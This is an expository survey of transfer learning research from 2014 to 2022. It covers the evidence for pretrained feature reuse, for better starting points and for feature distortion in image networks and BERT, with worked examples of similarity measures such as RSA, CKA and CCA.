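# Feature reuse and feature distortion in transfer learning before large language models

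## Pretraining, fine-tuning and how change inside a network is measured

Transfer learning means training a neural network on one task and then adapting it to another. Pretraining uses a large general dataset, and fine-tuning continues the training on a usually much smaller dataset from the target task. Between 2014 and about 2022 this became the usual way to build image and text classifiers, and researchers disagreed about how fine-tuning affects what a network learned in pretraining. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2014) opened the period with layer-by-layer experiments on image networks. The period predates large language models only in the sense of large models that generate text, since BERT, the text network at the centre of much of the dispute, is also a language model.

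### Layers, features and three kinds of network

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, combines them using its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and passes on a new list, its activations. A feature is a property of the input that those activations encode, such as an edge, a texture or a word's part of speech. Whatever the dataset, image networks learn much the same features in their first layer, which detects edges at various angles and blobs of colour. Yosinski and colleagues call these features general. They call the last layer's features specific, because each of its output units stands for one class of the training set.

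The convolutional network, the standard image network for most of these years, slides small filters across the picture, so that a filter responds to its pattern wherever the pattern occurs. *On the Behavior of Convolutional Nets for Feature Extraction* (Garcia-Gasulla, Parés and colleagues, 2017) analyzes VGG16, a network with 13 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. Every unit in a fully connected layer receives all the activations of the layer below. The first layer of VGG16 has 64 filters, and its last convolutional layer has 512.

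*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) replaced convolutions with a transformer, a design first built for text. Its vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch like a word, so a 224 by 224 pixel image cut into 16 by 16 pixel patches becomes a sequence of 196 patches. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head computes how much every position in the sequence should draw from each of the others.

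*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a transformer encoder of the same name. It takes in a whole passage at once and produces activations for each token (a word or a piece of one), whereas a generative model produces the next word. Pretraining selects 15% of the tokens at random, hides most of them, and trains the network to predict the originals from the text on both sides. The smaller version has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, 768 activations per token in each layer, and 110 million weights. Every input begins with a CLS token (short for "classification"), which doesn't represent a word. Its last-layer activations serve as a summary of the whole input.

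### From photographs to X-rays, and from BERT to sentence pairs

ImageNet, the usual pretraining set for image networks, has 1,281,167 labelled training photographs in 1,000 classes, such as tabby cat, lynx and cheetah. In *CheXNet*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) adapted a 121-layer convolutional network with ImageNet weights to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. They replaced its final layer with a new one that has a single output, the probability of pneumonia. This new output layer is called the head. A new head usually starts from random values because the old task has no matching weights to copy. ImageNet, for example, has no pneumonia class. They then trained all 121 layers on 98,637 X-rays.

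ImageNet photographs and X-rays have little in common. *Transfusion* (Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) points out that an ImageNet photograph often has one clear subject, whereas the sign of pneumonia in an X-ray is a local patch of white in an image that otherwise looks like all the others. So it is not obvious how training on ImageNet would help a network read X-rays.

An example for text is MNLI, a collection of about 433,000 sentence pairs, each labeled by whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. For instance, "A woman is tuning a cello" entails "Someone has an instrument". To adapt BERT to this task, Devlin and colleagues join both sentences into one sequence with a separator between them, and attach a head that turns the 768 activations of the CLS token into one score per label. The head adds 3 × 768 = 2,304 weights to BERT's 110 million.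 They then train the new and old weights together for three passes through the data, which takes at most an hour on a single Google TPU, a chip made for such work.

Both cases are full fine-tuning, in which every weight may change. The alternative is to freeze the pretrained layers, so that their weights stay as they are, and train only the head. With a linear head this is linear probing. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, write the whole network as

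$$f(x) = v^\top g_B(x),$$

where $g_B$ stands for the pretrained layers with weights $B$, and $v$ for the head. Linear probing holds $B$ at its pretrained value and fits $v$; full fine-tuning moves both by gradient descent, that is, by small steps that each reduce the error on the training data. There are compromises. One can freeze only the lower layers, or one can do the two things in turn. *CovidAID* (2020) describes a COVID-19 detector built in the second way: its developers put a new four-output head on a frozen CheXNet, trained the head alone for about 30 passes through the data, and then trained the entire network for 10 more. Kumar and colleagues call this sequence LP-FT, for linear probing and then fine-tuning.

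How well each of these methods performs depends on where the test inputs come from. An in-distribution (ID) test uses new examples from the same source as the fine-tuning data, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses examples from a different source. For example, a ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, was pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. It classified 98% of CIFAR-10's test images correctly, but only 82% of those in STL, another collection with nearly the same classes.

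### Three views of what fine-tuning does

The reuse view is that a fine-tuned network solves the new task with features it learned in pretraining. A second view is that pretraining mainly gives training a better start, for instance through weight statistics (the mean and variance of each layer's weights), which can be copied without copying any features. A third view is that full fine-tuning distorts good features by changing them more for inputs like the fine-tuning data than for other inputs, and that the head then fits only the changed features.

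These positions are more compatible than they sound. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, concluded that successful transfer needs feature reuse and also benefits from low-level statistics unrelated to visual features.

All three bear on the reweighting account, a more general claim that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly existing features and mechanisms affect the output, and builds few new ones. If the account is right, we should expect reuse. If pretraining mainly supplies a better starting point, the features the network relies on after fine-tuning may well be new, which would be evidence against the account. Distortion is harder to classify because a distorted feature is an old one, but fine-tuning has done more than change how strongly it affects the output.

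### Four kinds of evidence

The simplest way to measure the effect of pretraining is to train the same architecture twice, once from pretrained weights and once from random ones, and compare test accuracy. Kumar and colleagues cite figures for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, which reaches 94% from scratch and 98% after pretraining on ImageNet without labels. Both runs minimise the same training loss and differ only in their starting weights. The four-point gain therefore shows that the pretrained weights helped, but not whether the benefit came from the features in them or from some simpler property of the weights.

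A second measurement is distance in weight space, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between each weight before and after fine-tuning. For chest X-rays, Neyshabur and colleagues found that a fine-tuned network ended about 237 units from its ImageNet weights, while a network trained on the same X-rays from random values ended about 598 units from them. The units have no meaning of their own, so the distances are useful only for comparison, and even comparisons can mislead. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, increases the distance without changing what the network computes.

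Diagnostic probes use a network's activations instead of its weights. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained a small linear classifier on the activations of one layer without changing the network. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the probes' error in classifying images fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last. Probes can also predict labels that the network was not trained to predict. Researchers have probed BERT for parts of speech, syntactic relations between words, and which expressions refer to the same person or thing.

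Linear probing and linear diagnostic probes involve the same arithmetic, which causes some confusion in the literature. Linear probing produces a classifier for use, while a diagnostic probe measures whether a layer's activations encode a given property. The network may encode a property without using it.

The remaining kind of evidence is representation similarity, a score for how alike two networks' activations are on the same inputs. It needs no labels, so researchers can compute it on any text or image, including OOD inputs. The comparison is difficult because a neuron in one network need not correspond to the neuron in the same position in another, and the two layers may differ in size.

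### RSA on three X-rays, with CKA and CCA for comparison

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids this obstacle by comparing the relations between inputs in each network instead of comparing neurons across networks. The method comes from neuroscience, where the mismatch is worse. For example, *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* uses RSA to compare brain scans and electrical recordings for 24 objects with the layers of a convolutional network. The procedure has four steps.

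1. Run the same $n$ inputs through both networks and record the activations at the chosen layer.
2. Within each network separately, compute the similarity of every pair of inputs. This gives two $n \times n$ matrices.
3. From each matrix keep only the entries above the diagonal, $n(n-1)/2$ of them, since the rest are repeats or compare an input with itself.
4. Correlate the two lists. The correlation is the RSA score.

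*ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of such measures, allows different choices of similarity function in step 2 and of comparison in step 4. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) used cosine similarity (the dot product of two activation lists divided by the product of their Euclidean lengths) for step 2 and Pearson correlation for step 4. Their 5,000 input tokens gave about 12.5 million pairs.

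For example, suppose a layer with two neurons processes three X-rays, where A shows a healthy lung, B mild pneumonia and C severe pneumonia. The pretrained network gives activations (1, 0) for A, (4, 3) for B and (0, 1) for C. Fine-tuning changes only B's activations, to (3, 4). The cosine similarity between the activations for A and B then falls from 4/5 to 3/5.

| Pair | Pretrained | Fine-tuned |
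|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| A and C | 0 | 0 |
| B and C | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Each column has a mean of 0.467. Subtracting it leaves 0.333, −0.467 and 0.133 in the first column, and 0.133, −0.467 and 0.333 in the second. Multiplying the two deviations in each row and adding the products gives 0.307. The squared deviations in each column sum to 0.347, so the correlation is 0.307/0.347, or 0.88. The correlation is high even though the mild pneumonia was closer to the healthy lung before and is now closer to the severe case, the one change a doctor would care about.

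Suppose fine-tuning had instead rotated every activation by a quarter turn, to (0, 1), (−3, 4) and (−1, 0). Every input's activations change, but all the cosines stay the same, so the score is exactly 1. It is reasonable for the score to ignore the rotation, because the next layer can cancel it by rotating its own weights.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, brought to the comparison of neural networks, differs from this form of RSA in using dot products instead of cosines, after subtracting each neuron's mean, so that inputs with large activations count for more. Write the activations as matrices $X$ and $Y$, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. Linear CKA is then

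$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F \, \|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For the X-rays with B moved, CKA comes to 0.99 where RSA gave 0.88, largely because B's activations are five times as long as the others and dominate the sums.

Unlike both, canonical correlation analysis (CCA) compares neurons, though only in combination. It finds a weighted sum of one network's neurons and a weighted sum of the other's that correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs, then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. Raghu and colleagues used it on their medical networks. Because CCA is free to choose the weights, it can give high scores to unrelated activations. In the X-ray example it gives a perfect 1, and it would do so for almost any activations,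 since two neurons can fit all the variation among three inputs once the means are removed. Kornblith and colleagues prove more generally that a score that is unchanged by every invertible linear transformation, as CCA is, cannot distinguish two representations if each has as many independent directions as there are inputs. They also trained ten networks of the same design from different random starts and tested how well each measure matched corresponding layers. Linear CKA matched 99.3% correctly, while CCA with averaged correlations matched 1.4%. However, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that the standard version of CKA can come out too high on small samples.

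## The case that fine-tuned image networks reuse pretrained features

One way to test whether features learned on one task are useful for another is to copy them into a new network and see whether they still work. Yosinski and colleagues did this within ImageNet. They randomly split its 1,000 classes into two sets of 500, A and B, each with about 645,000 photographs, and trained an eight-layer convolutional network on each set. The baseline was the network trained on B, which classified 62.5% of B's test photographs correctly.

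For each *n* from 1 to 7, they then copied the first *n* layers of network A, froze them, put new layers with random weights on top and trained those on B. If the new network matches the baseline, the copied features are general, at least for B. If it does worse, the obvious explanation is that the features are too specific to A.

Accuracy could also fall because neighbouring layers adjust to each other during training, and new layers on top of a frozen one may not find the same arrangement again, even when the frozen features suit the task perfectly. Yosinski and colleagues call this fragile co-adaptation. They measured it with a control they named the "selffer" network, in which the frozen layers come from network B itself and the upper layers are retrained from scratch on task B. Its features can't be specific to the wrong task, so any loss of accuracy must come from broken co-adaptation.

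Layers 1 and 2 transferred almost perfectly. Adding the third layer reduced accuracy slightly, and copying four to seven layers reduced it more. But the selffer networks also lost accuracy from layer 3 on, most at layers 4 and 5, before returning almost to the baseline at layers 6 and 7. So broken co-adaptation explains most of the loss at layers 3 to 5, and specificity explains most of it at layers 6 and 7. Without the selffer control, the middle layers would have looked much more specific than they are.

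When Yosinski and colleagues let the copied layers train too, the accuracy losses disappeared. These networks beat the baseline by 1.6% on average, and by 2.1% when at least five layers came from A. Longer training doesn't explain the gain, because selffer networks with unfrozen layers trained for just as long and still finished 1.4% behind the transfer networks on average. A shortage of data doesn't explain it either, because B was not a small dataset. Some effect of pretraining on A lasted through 450,000 further training steps, although the accuracy figures alone don't show that A's features did.

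### How far up the general features reach

The random split makes transfer easy because both halves contain several kinds of cat. Yosinski and colleagues therefore made a harder split between 551 classes of man-made things and 449 classes of natural things. With frozen layers, the performance loss at the top of the network grew from 8% to 25%. Features from the distant task still worked much better than random, untrained filters, which brought performance close to chance when used in three or more layers.

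How much of the network is worth changing also depends on the amount of data. Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, fine-tuned an ImageNet network to find objects in the PASCAL photographs. With about 13,000 labelled objects, the network scored 54.1 out of 100 when they fine-tuned every layer and 53.3 when they fine-tuned only the two fully connected layers. They concluded that with little data fine-tuning amounts to "rewiring" those two layers. With about 37,000 labelled objects, the scores were 59.2 and 56.0, so changing the lower layers had become worthwhile. This is a problem for any simple claim that lower features are general, because the pretrained ones were good enough for the new task but could be improved with enough data.

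In *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025) repeated the man-made and natural split with a more recent network, ResNet-50. It kept 92.5% of its accuracy with all 49 convolutional layers frozen. Smaller networks of the same family kept less, and the smallest did about as badly as the 2014 network. The deeper, more accurate networks therefore had less specificity, although they should have had more if specificity were simply a result of being in the upper layers.

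The same experiment on ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, showed no loss at any depth, but it was narrower because Babaiee and colleagues froze only the depthwise filters. These filters detect spatial patterns within one channel (one filter's output across the image), and separate pointwise layers then mix the channels. An ordinary convolution does both together. Shuffling the depthwise filters between layers reduced accuracy from 86.9% to 86.2%, so they can hold very little that is specific to a particular layer. *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs* (2025) reduces thousands of such filters to shifted and rescaled versions of eight.

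If the network has a detector for dogs, it must then depend on how the pointwise layers combine these simple patterns. When Babaiee and colleagues froze the pointwise layers instead, accuracy on food photographs fell from 87.6% to 63.6%, even though the layers came from a network trained on the same photographs. This repeats the selffer result of 2014 and does not show whether the combinations are specific to one task.

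### Shuffled pictures

Neyshabur and colleagues examined what remains of an ImageNet network after full fine-tuning. They trained ResNet-50s on four target datasets, starting from either ImageNet weights or random ones and using 50,000 training images from each dataset. One dataset was CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. The other three came from DomainNet, which contains images of 345 kinds of object in different styles: "real" (mostly photographs), clipart, and "quickdraw" (rough drawings by players of an online game).

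Pretraining helped on all four datasets, and most on the photographs. On clipart it raised accuracy from 58% to 74%. If fine-tuned networks reuse pretrained features, the benefit should be largest where the images look most like ImageNet. Any benefit on X-rays and rough drawings is harder to explain by feature reuse.

To separate features from other benefits, Neyshabur and colleagues cut the target images into square blocks and shuffled the blocks. A large block may still contain a whole wheel or ear. With blocks of one pixel, all that remains is the collection of colours in the image, and edge or texture detectors have nothing left to detect. They trained both kinds of network on the shuffled images and measured the benefit of pretraining as

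$$\frac{A_{\text{pretrained}} - A_{\text{scratch}}}{A_{\text{pretrained}}},$$

where $A$ is test accuracy. The clipart accuracies above, for example, give about 22%.

On photographs and clipart, this benefit shrank as the blocks got smaller. This is strong evidence for reuse, because the pretrained weights stayed the same and only the visual structure of the target images changed. The benefit did not shrink in this way on quickdraw, so something other than visual features must have been helping there.

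Training speed gave a different result. Networks that started from ImageNet weights learned the shuffled images at a fairly steady speed whatever the block size, whereas networks that started from random weights slowed down drastically as the blocks shrank. The pretrained networks kept their advantage even when shuffling made their visual features useless, so reuse of those features can't explain it. Neyshabur and colleagues attribute it to "low-level statistics" of the data, meaning the distribution of pixel values. That explanation describes what the shuffling left in the images but doesn't identify what in the weights makes training faster. Copying only the statistics of the pretrained weights into a new network tests this more directly.

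Neyshabur and colleagues also started fine-tuning from earlier points in the ImageNet training. The gain in speed began to level off after 10 passes through ImageNet. Final accuracy kept improving until about pass 60 on photographs and clipart, but only until about pass 10 on quickdraw. The natural interpretation is that the ImageNet network first acquires something that makes any further training faster, then goes on learning visual features that help only with images that resemble ImageNet's.

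### Mistakes, activations and weights

If two fine-tuned networks reuse the same features, they should make similar mistakes. Neyshabur and colleagues report that they do, but their counts for clipart support this less once total mistakes are considered. Exactly one network was wrong on 1,203 test images for a fine-tuned pair and on 1,631 for a pair trained from scratch, but the fine-tuned networks also made far fewer mistakes overall. Among the images that at least one network in a pair got wrong, both were wrong on 72% for the fine-tuned pair and 77% for the pair trained from scratch.

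The X-ray counts are a fairer comparison because the two kinds of network are almost equally accurate on X-rays. For all five diseases tested, the fine-tuned pair shared more of its mistakes, by 2 to 6 percentage points, which is a small but real effect.

The activations are more informative. The table lists their CKA scores on X-rays for the first convolution of the ResNet-50 and the four groups of layers above it.

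| Part of the network | Fine-tuned and pretrained | Two fine-tuned | Two from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Group 1 | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| Group 2 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| Group 3 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| Group 4 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

Neyshabur and colleagues take the high similarity scores between two fine-tuned networks as a sign that both reuse the same pretrained features. This explanation is plausible near the input, where both networks also resemble the pretrained one. In the last group of layers, similarity to the pretrained network falls to 0.05, so there is little sign of old features for the head to reuse. In the middle groups, the fine-tuned networks resemble each other about twice as much as either resembles the pretrained network. They seem to have changed in similar ways there, which is different from reusing the same features.

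The results on Clipart are less consistent, with similarity to the pretrained network falling from 0.33 to 0.15 and then rising to 0.50 in the last group. The scores for networks trained from scratch are also surprisingly close to zero in the first layer, where image networks usually learn much the same edges and blobs. The differences between columns are therefore safer to use than the exact values, especially given the wider doubts about CKA.

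Two networks fine-tuned on DomainNet's photographs ended with weights 193 units apart, while two trained from scratch ended 815 apart. Much of this difference comes from the starting points, because the fine-tuned networks began from identical weights and the others from different random ones. On X-rays the gap was much smaller, with 200 units between the fine-tuned networks and 255 between those trained from scratch.

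### The shared loss basin

A better test of whether two networks have found the same solution is to mix them. Let $\Theta_1$ and $\Theta_2$ be the complete weights of two trained networks. Neyshabur and colleagues tested the networks

$$\Theta_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,\Theta_1 + \lambda\,\Theta_2, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1,$$

which lie on a straight line between them. At $\lambda = 0.5$ every weight is the average of the two originals. One would expect such a mixture to work badly, because a network's layers multiply and transform each other's outputs, and the average of two good networks need not be a good network. If the loss rises along the way, there is a barrier. If it stays low, the two networks lie in the same basin, a region of weights that all give similarly low loss.

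Two fine-tuned networks had no barrier between them, and some mixtures of the two were slightly better than either original. On photographs, the average error in the basin was 21.1%, and typical points differed from it by less than half a percentage point. Networks trained from scratch had clear barriers between them even when both started from the same random weights, so the common starting point has to be a trained one.

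The basin also extended across tasks. DomainNet uses the same 345 classes in every style, so Neyshabur and colleagues could interpolate between the weights of a network fine-tuned on clipart and one fine-tuned on photographs. They found no barrier between the two, and accuracy was higher in the middle of the path than at either end.

The shared basin may follow simply from the networks' shared history, so it is weaker evidence for reuse than it first appears. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) describes networks that train together on one task and then separate. If they separate late enough, which can still be early in training, no barrier forms between them. Fine-tuned networks share their entire pretraining, so one would expect them to share a basin too. The shared basin does show that fine-tuning stays fairly close to where pretraining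 ended, which is consistent with reuse, but it doesn't show which features the networks use.

*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) connects barriers to features more directly. Lubana and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR-10 pictures with a small box whose position revealed the correct label, and another on pictures without the box. The two networks relied on different features and had a barrier between them. They argue that a barrier implies different mechanisms, after allowing for differences in the order of neurons. This doesn't imply that networks without a barrier share mechanisms. They also show that ordinary fine-tuning on clean pictures can leave a network dependent on a misleading cue from its earlier training, so if fine-tuning reuses features, those can include bad ones.

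The shared basin isn't universal, either. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) found large barriers between some pairs of fine-tuned text classifiers. The classifiers fell into clusters with no barriers inside them, and different clusters generalized differently to specially designed test sentences. Neyshabur and colleagues had measured one kind of image network on four datasets, so *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) is mistaken to restate their finding as a theorem about fine-tuned models in general.

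Averaging only models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights has remained a good rule of thumb. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of methods for combining fine-tuned models, still ranks this shared start as the most important condition for averaging.

### Putting the old weights back

Neyshabur and colleagues also looked for where in the network reuse happens. In the basic experiment, they take a fine-tuned network, reset one module (a layer or a small block of layers) to its pretrained weights, and leave the rest unchanged. If the network still works, the module's pretrained weights were good enough. This measures reuse more directly than any similarity score, because it shows whether the rest of the fine-tuned network can work with the original features.

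A finer version moves the module only part of the way back and adds random noise. If a module's weights are $\theta^{\text{start}}$ before fine-tuning and $\theta^{\text{end}}$ after it, its criticality is the smallest value of

$$\frac{\alpha^2\,\|\theta^{\text{end}}-\theta^{\text{start}}\|^2}{\sigma^2}$$

for which the network's average loss stays below a chosen limit when the module's weights are $(1-\alpha)\theta^{\text{start}} + \alpha\theta^{\text{end}}$ plus noise of size $\sigma$. Both $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ lie between 0 and 1. A module scores low if it can go most of the way back (small $\alpha$) and also tolerate a lot of noise (large $\sigma$).

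Criticality generally rose from the input towards the output, which agrees with the 2014 finding that lower layers are more general. The head was also critical, as expected, because its old weights were random. On X-rays, the first convolution counted as critical too. This fits the finding less well, because restoring the original first-layer features should do little harm if they are the most general. Colour may be part of the reason, because ImageNet filters respond to colours and X-rays are grey.

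### Dog detectors that become waterfall detectors

Unlike these measurements, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) identifies particular features. It compares the areas of an image where a unit is most active with areas that people have labelled as, say, "dog" or "grass". After an ImageNet network was fine-tuned on Places, a collection of scenes such as pastures, 139 of the 256 units (54%) in the last convolutional layer still detected the same thing. When a Places network was fine-tuned on ImageNet, 135 did.

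The other 117 units in the first experiment had changed, but most of their new concepts resembled the old ones. The resemblance was in shape for 47 units, texture for 31, colour for 18 and type of object for 13. The remaining 8 showed no clear resemblance. Two dog detectors became detectors for horses and cows. A third, for white dogs, became a waterfall detector, with "white" and "crystalline" as intermediate concepts.

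The waterfall detector shows how loosely people use the word "reuse". Fine-tuning gave a new purpose to a unit that already responded to something white and textured, which is reuse of the unit. But nothing in the unit's published history suggests that it detected waterfalls before, so by the stricter definition that the reuse view requires, the waterfall feature is new. The count of resemblances also tends to overstate reuse, since many unrelated pairs of concepts share a shape, texture or colour.

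Szabó, Katona and colleagues (2020), in *Visualizing Transfer Learning*, found the same mixture when they fine-tuned an ImageNet network, with no layers frozen, on CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 face photographs. To picture what each channel responds to, they repeatedly adjusted an image to make the channel more active. They then compared the pictures from before and after fine-tuning.

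In the lowest layers, usually only the detectors' preferred colours changed. In the middle layers, some detectors for human facial features developed directly from detectors for parts of animal faces, since ImageNet contains many animal faces of a suitable size. In higher layers, some detectors for facial features had no obvious precursor, and some of these appeared after only 100 to 600 training images. Szabó and colleagues think that the network learned them during fine-tuning, because visualizations from before fine-tuning rarely show anything similar in those layers.

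A network is unlikely to build a face detector this quickly from a few hundred images unless most of the parts were already there. A face feature could also have existed before fine-tuning as a combination of several channels, which pictures of single channels would not reveal. Szabó and colleagues are cautious about this kind of evidence and warn that people tend to make up stories about ambiguous images.

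### What the reuse view commits its holders to

A defensible version of the feature-reuse claim is that the lower and middle layers of a fine-tuned image network mostly keep their pretrained features, while the upper layers adapt or replace theirs, and do so more when the target images differ greatly from the pretraining images or when target data is plentiful. The evidence rules out the stronger claim that every feature existed before fine-tuning. If the weaker claim is right, freezing the lower layers should reduce accuracy only slightly when data is scarce, and the accuracy gain from pretraining should shrink as the target images look less like the pretraining images. The second prediction fails on quickdraw, at least when shuffling makes the drawings even less like photographs.

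Like the reweighting account, this view implies that fine-tuning should mostly change how features connect to answers. The clearest support came later. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) studied CLIP, a vision transformer trained together with a text network to match images with captions. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a large set of directions. Only a few directions are active for any input, and many correspond to a recognizable concept.

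Adapting CLIP to a set of flower photographs raised its accuracy on the classes used for training from 56% to 88%. Yet about 11 of the most active concepts for each class stayed the same, and on average only 0.01 were new. The gain came almost entirely from a better mapping between existing concepts and flower names. The exception among 11 datasets was EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, where about 7 concepts per class stayed the same and 4 were new.

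However, this adaptation method freezes all of CLIP's weights and only adds trainable tokens to the input and the first few layers, so one would expect it to create few new features. The results on faces and scenes suggest that full fine-tuning creates more, so the CLIP results can't settle whether fully fine-tuned networks reuse pretrained features.

Finally, holders of the reuse view need some other explanation for the faster training on shuffled images.

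## The case that pretraining mainly gives training a better start

Starting from ImageNet weights speeds up training even on shuffled images, where the network's visual features are useless. This may be because pretraining leaves the weights in a state that is easy to train from, whatever features they encode. If that is the main benefit, a network that starts from random weights should reach the same accuracy if it trains for long enough, and some property simpler than features should explain the difference in speed. The best evidence on accuracy comes from object detection in everyday photographs, and the best evidence on speed comes from medical images.

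### Longer training on COCO

In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) trained Mask R-CNN, a detector that draws a box around each object in an image, names it and traces its outline. They used COCO, a collection of photographs in which people have marked the position of each object. Its training set has 118,287 photographs, with about seven objects in each. The detector's core is an ordinary image network called the backbone, which usually started from ImageNet weights. He and colleagues started it from random weights and found that they needed only two changes.

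One change was to normalization. Batch normalization, a standard part of a ResNet, rescales activations by their mean and variance over the images processed together. Detectors use such large images that only a couple fit on each chip, too few to estimate the mean and variance well. Fine-tuned detectors avoid the problem by keeping the mean and variance from ImageNet, which a network trained from scratch doesn't have. He and colleagues therefore used either group normalization, which works within each image, or a version of batch normalization that pools the estimates across chips. So part of the apparent need for pretraining had come from small batches.

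The other change was longer training. He and colleagues compared five schedules, from "2x" (180,000 steps) to "6x" (540,000 steps). The scores below are average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects, names them correctly and places the boxes accurately.

| Backbone and start | 2x | 3x | 4x | 5x | 6x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, random | 36.8 | 39.5 | 40.6 | 40.7 | 41.3 |
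| ResNet-50, pretrained | 40.3 | 40.8 | 40.9 | 40.9 | 41.1 |
| ResNet-101, random | 38.2 | 41.0 | 41.8 | 42.2 | 42.7 |
| ResNet-101, pretrained | 41.8 | 42.3 | 42.3 | 41.9 | 42.2 |

On the shortest schedule, pretraining seems to add about 3.5 points, but on the longest, the networks that started from random weights are slightly ahead. Anyone who compared the two only on the usual fine-tuning schedule would have mistaken faster training for higher final accuracy.

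The comparison is roughly fair even though the network trained from scratch takes three times as many steps, because the pretrained network had already gone through ImageNet about 100 times. An ImageNet photograph enters the network at 224 by 224 pixels and a COCO photograph at about 800 by 1,333. Pretraining plus the 2x schedule therefore comes to about 9.5 trillion pixels, and the 6x schedule from scratch comes to about 9.1 trillion.

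Pretraining helped least where exact position mattered. Under a stricter test of how well the boxes fit, the ResNet-50 trained from scratch led by 1.0 point. In locating points on the human body, it matched the pretrained one on the 2x schedule, with 65.6 against 65.5. This makes sense because ImageNet's labels show what is in a photograph but not where it is.

He and colleagues then reduced the training data. They tuned the training settings for the pretrained network and used the same settings for the randomly initialized one. With 35,000 photographs, both reached 36.3 AP. With 10,000, less than a tenth of COCO, the pretrained network reached 26.0 after 60,000 steps, and the randomly initialized network reached 25.9 after 220,000. With fewer photographs, training from scratch did much worse than pretraining, scoring 9.3 against 16.0 with 3,500 photographs and 3.5 against 9.9 with 1,000.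 Tuning the settings separately for the randomly initialized network raised its score with 1,000 photographs only to 5.4. Training from scratch also did worse on PASCAL VOC (77.6 against 82.7), which has about 15,000 training photographs but an average of only 2.3 objects in each.

In the experiment with 1,000 photographs, both networks eventually fitted the training photographs equally well, but the pretrained one did much better on new photographs. This is a problem for the view that pretraining only speeds up training, because easier optimization alone can't explain the difference.

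The success of training from scratch on COCO is also weaker evidence against feature reuse than it seems. Kaiming He and colleagues think that a network trained from scratch needs the extra steps to learn edges and textures that ImageNet weights already supply. If they are right, the head start from pretraining consists of features. Their experiments show that a detector can do without pretrained features when it has enough data and training time, but they don't show that a fine-tuned detector stops using them.

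Li, Zhang and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Training from Scratch for Object Detection*, confirmed the main result and found a substitute for ImageNet that takes less compute. They pretrained the detector on small versions of the COCO photographs and then fine-tuned it on the full-sized ones. It reached 41.7 AP, against 39.2 for a detector that started from ImageNet. But their method pretrains the whole detector, while ImageNet pretrains only the backbone, so the better score doesn't necessarily come from better features.

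### When pretraining lowers accuracy

Zoph, Ghiasi and colleagues (2020) extended the COCO experiments in *Rethinking Pre-training and Self-training*, using a different detector and stronger data augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as flips, crops and resizing). They trained every network until further training stopped helping. Starting from ImageNet weights raised the score from 39.2 to 39.5 with the weakest augmentation, but lowered it from 44.3 to 43.3 with the strongest.

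That loss of a full point is hard to explain if pretraining affects only the speed of training. Its effects should then disappear by the end of training, but here the network never fully recovered from its starting weights. Zoph and colleagues suggest that good features for ImageNet may discard information about position, which COCO requires. Pretraining without labels, using a method called SimCLR, lowered a ResNet-50's score by 0.7, the same amount as pretraining with labels.

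With a fifth of the COCO photographs, about 24,000, pretraining raised the score from 30.7 to 33.3. An earlier study by He and colleagues found no such gain with even fewer photographs, so there is no fixed number of images above which pretraining stops helping. The two studies used different detectors, backbones and augmentation. On a much smaller task, labelling every pixel in PASCAL photographs, networks trained on about 1,500 photographs scored 85.2% with good pretrained weights and 41.5% without them.

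Zoph and colleagues also trained a detector from random weights on ImageNet classification and a fifth of COCO at the same time. It scored 33.6, slightly higher than the pretrained detector. So when data is scarce, the network benefits from learning from ImageNet's photographs, even if it doesn't do so before it sees COCO. This supports the view that features matter more than the starting point.

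Better pretraining changed the result again. In *Benchmarking Detection Transfer Learning with Vision Transformers* (2021), Li, Xie and colleagues, including all three researchers from the 2018 experiments, used vision transformers as backbones on the full COCO training set. The larger one scored 50.7 from random weights and 49.3 after ordinary ImageNet pretraining with labels. It scored 53.3 after pretraining to fill in hidden patches of the same photographs, even though the networks with random weights could train for up to four times as long. The earlier equality on COCO therefore depended partly on what the network had learned in pretraining.

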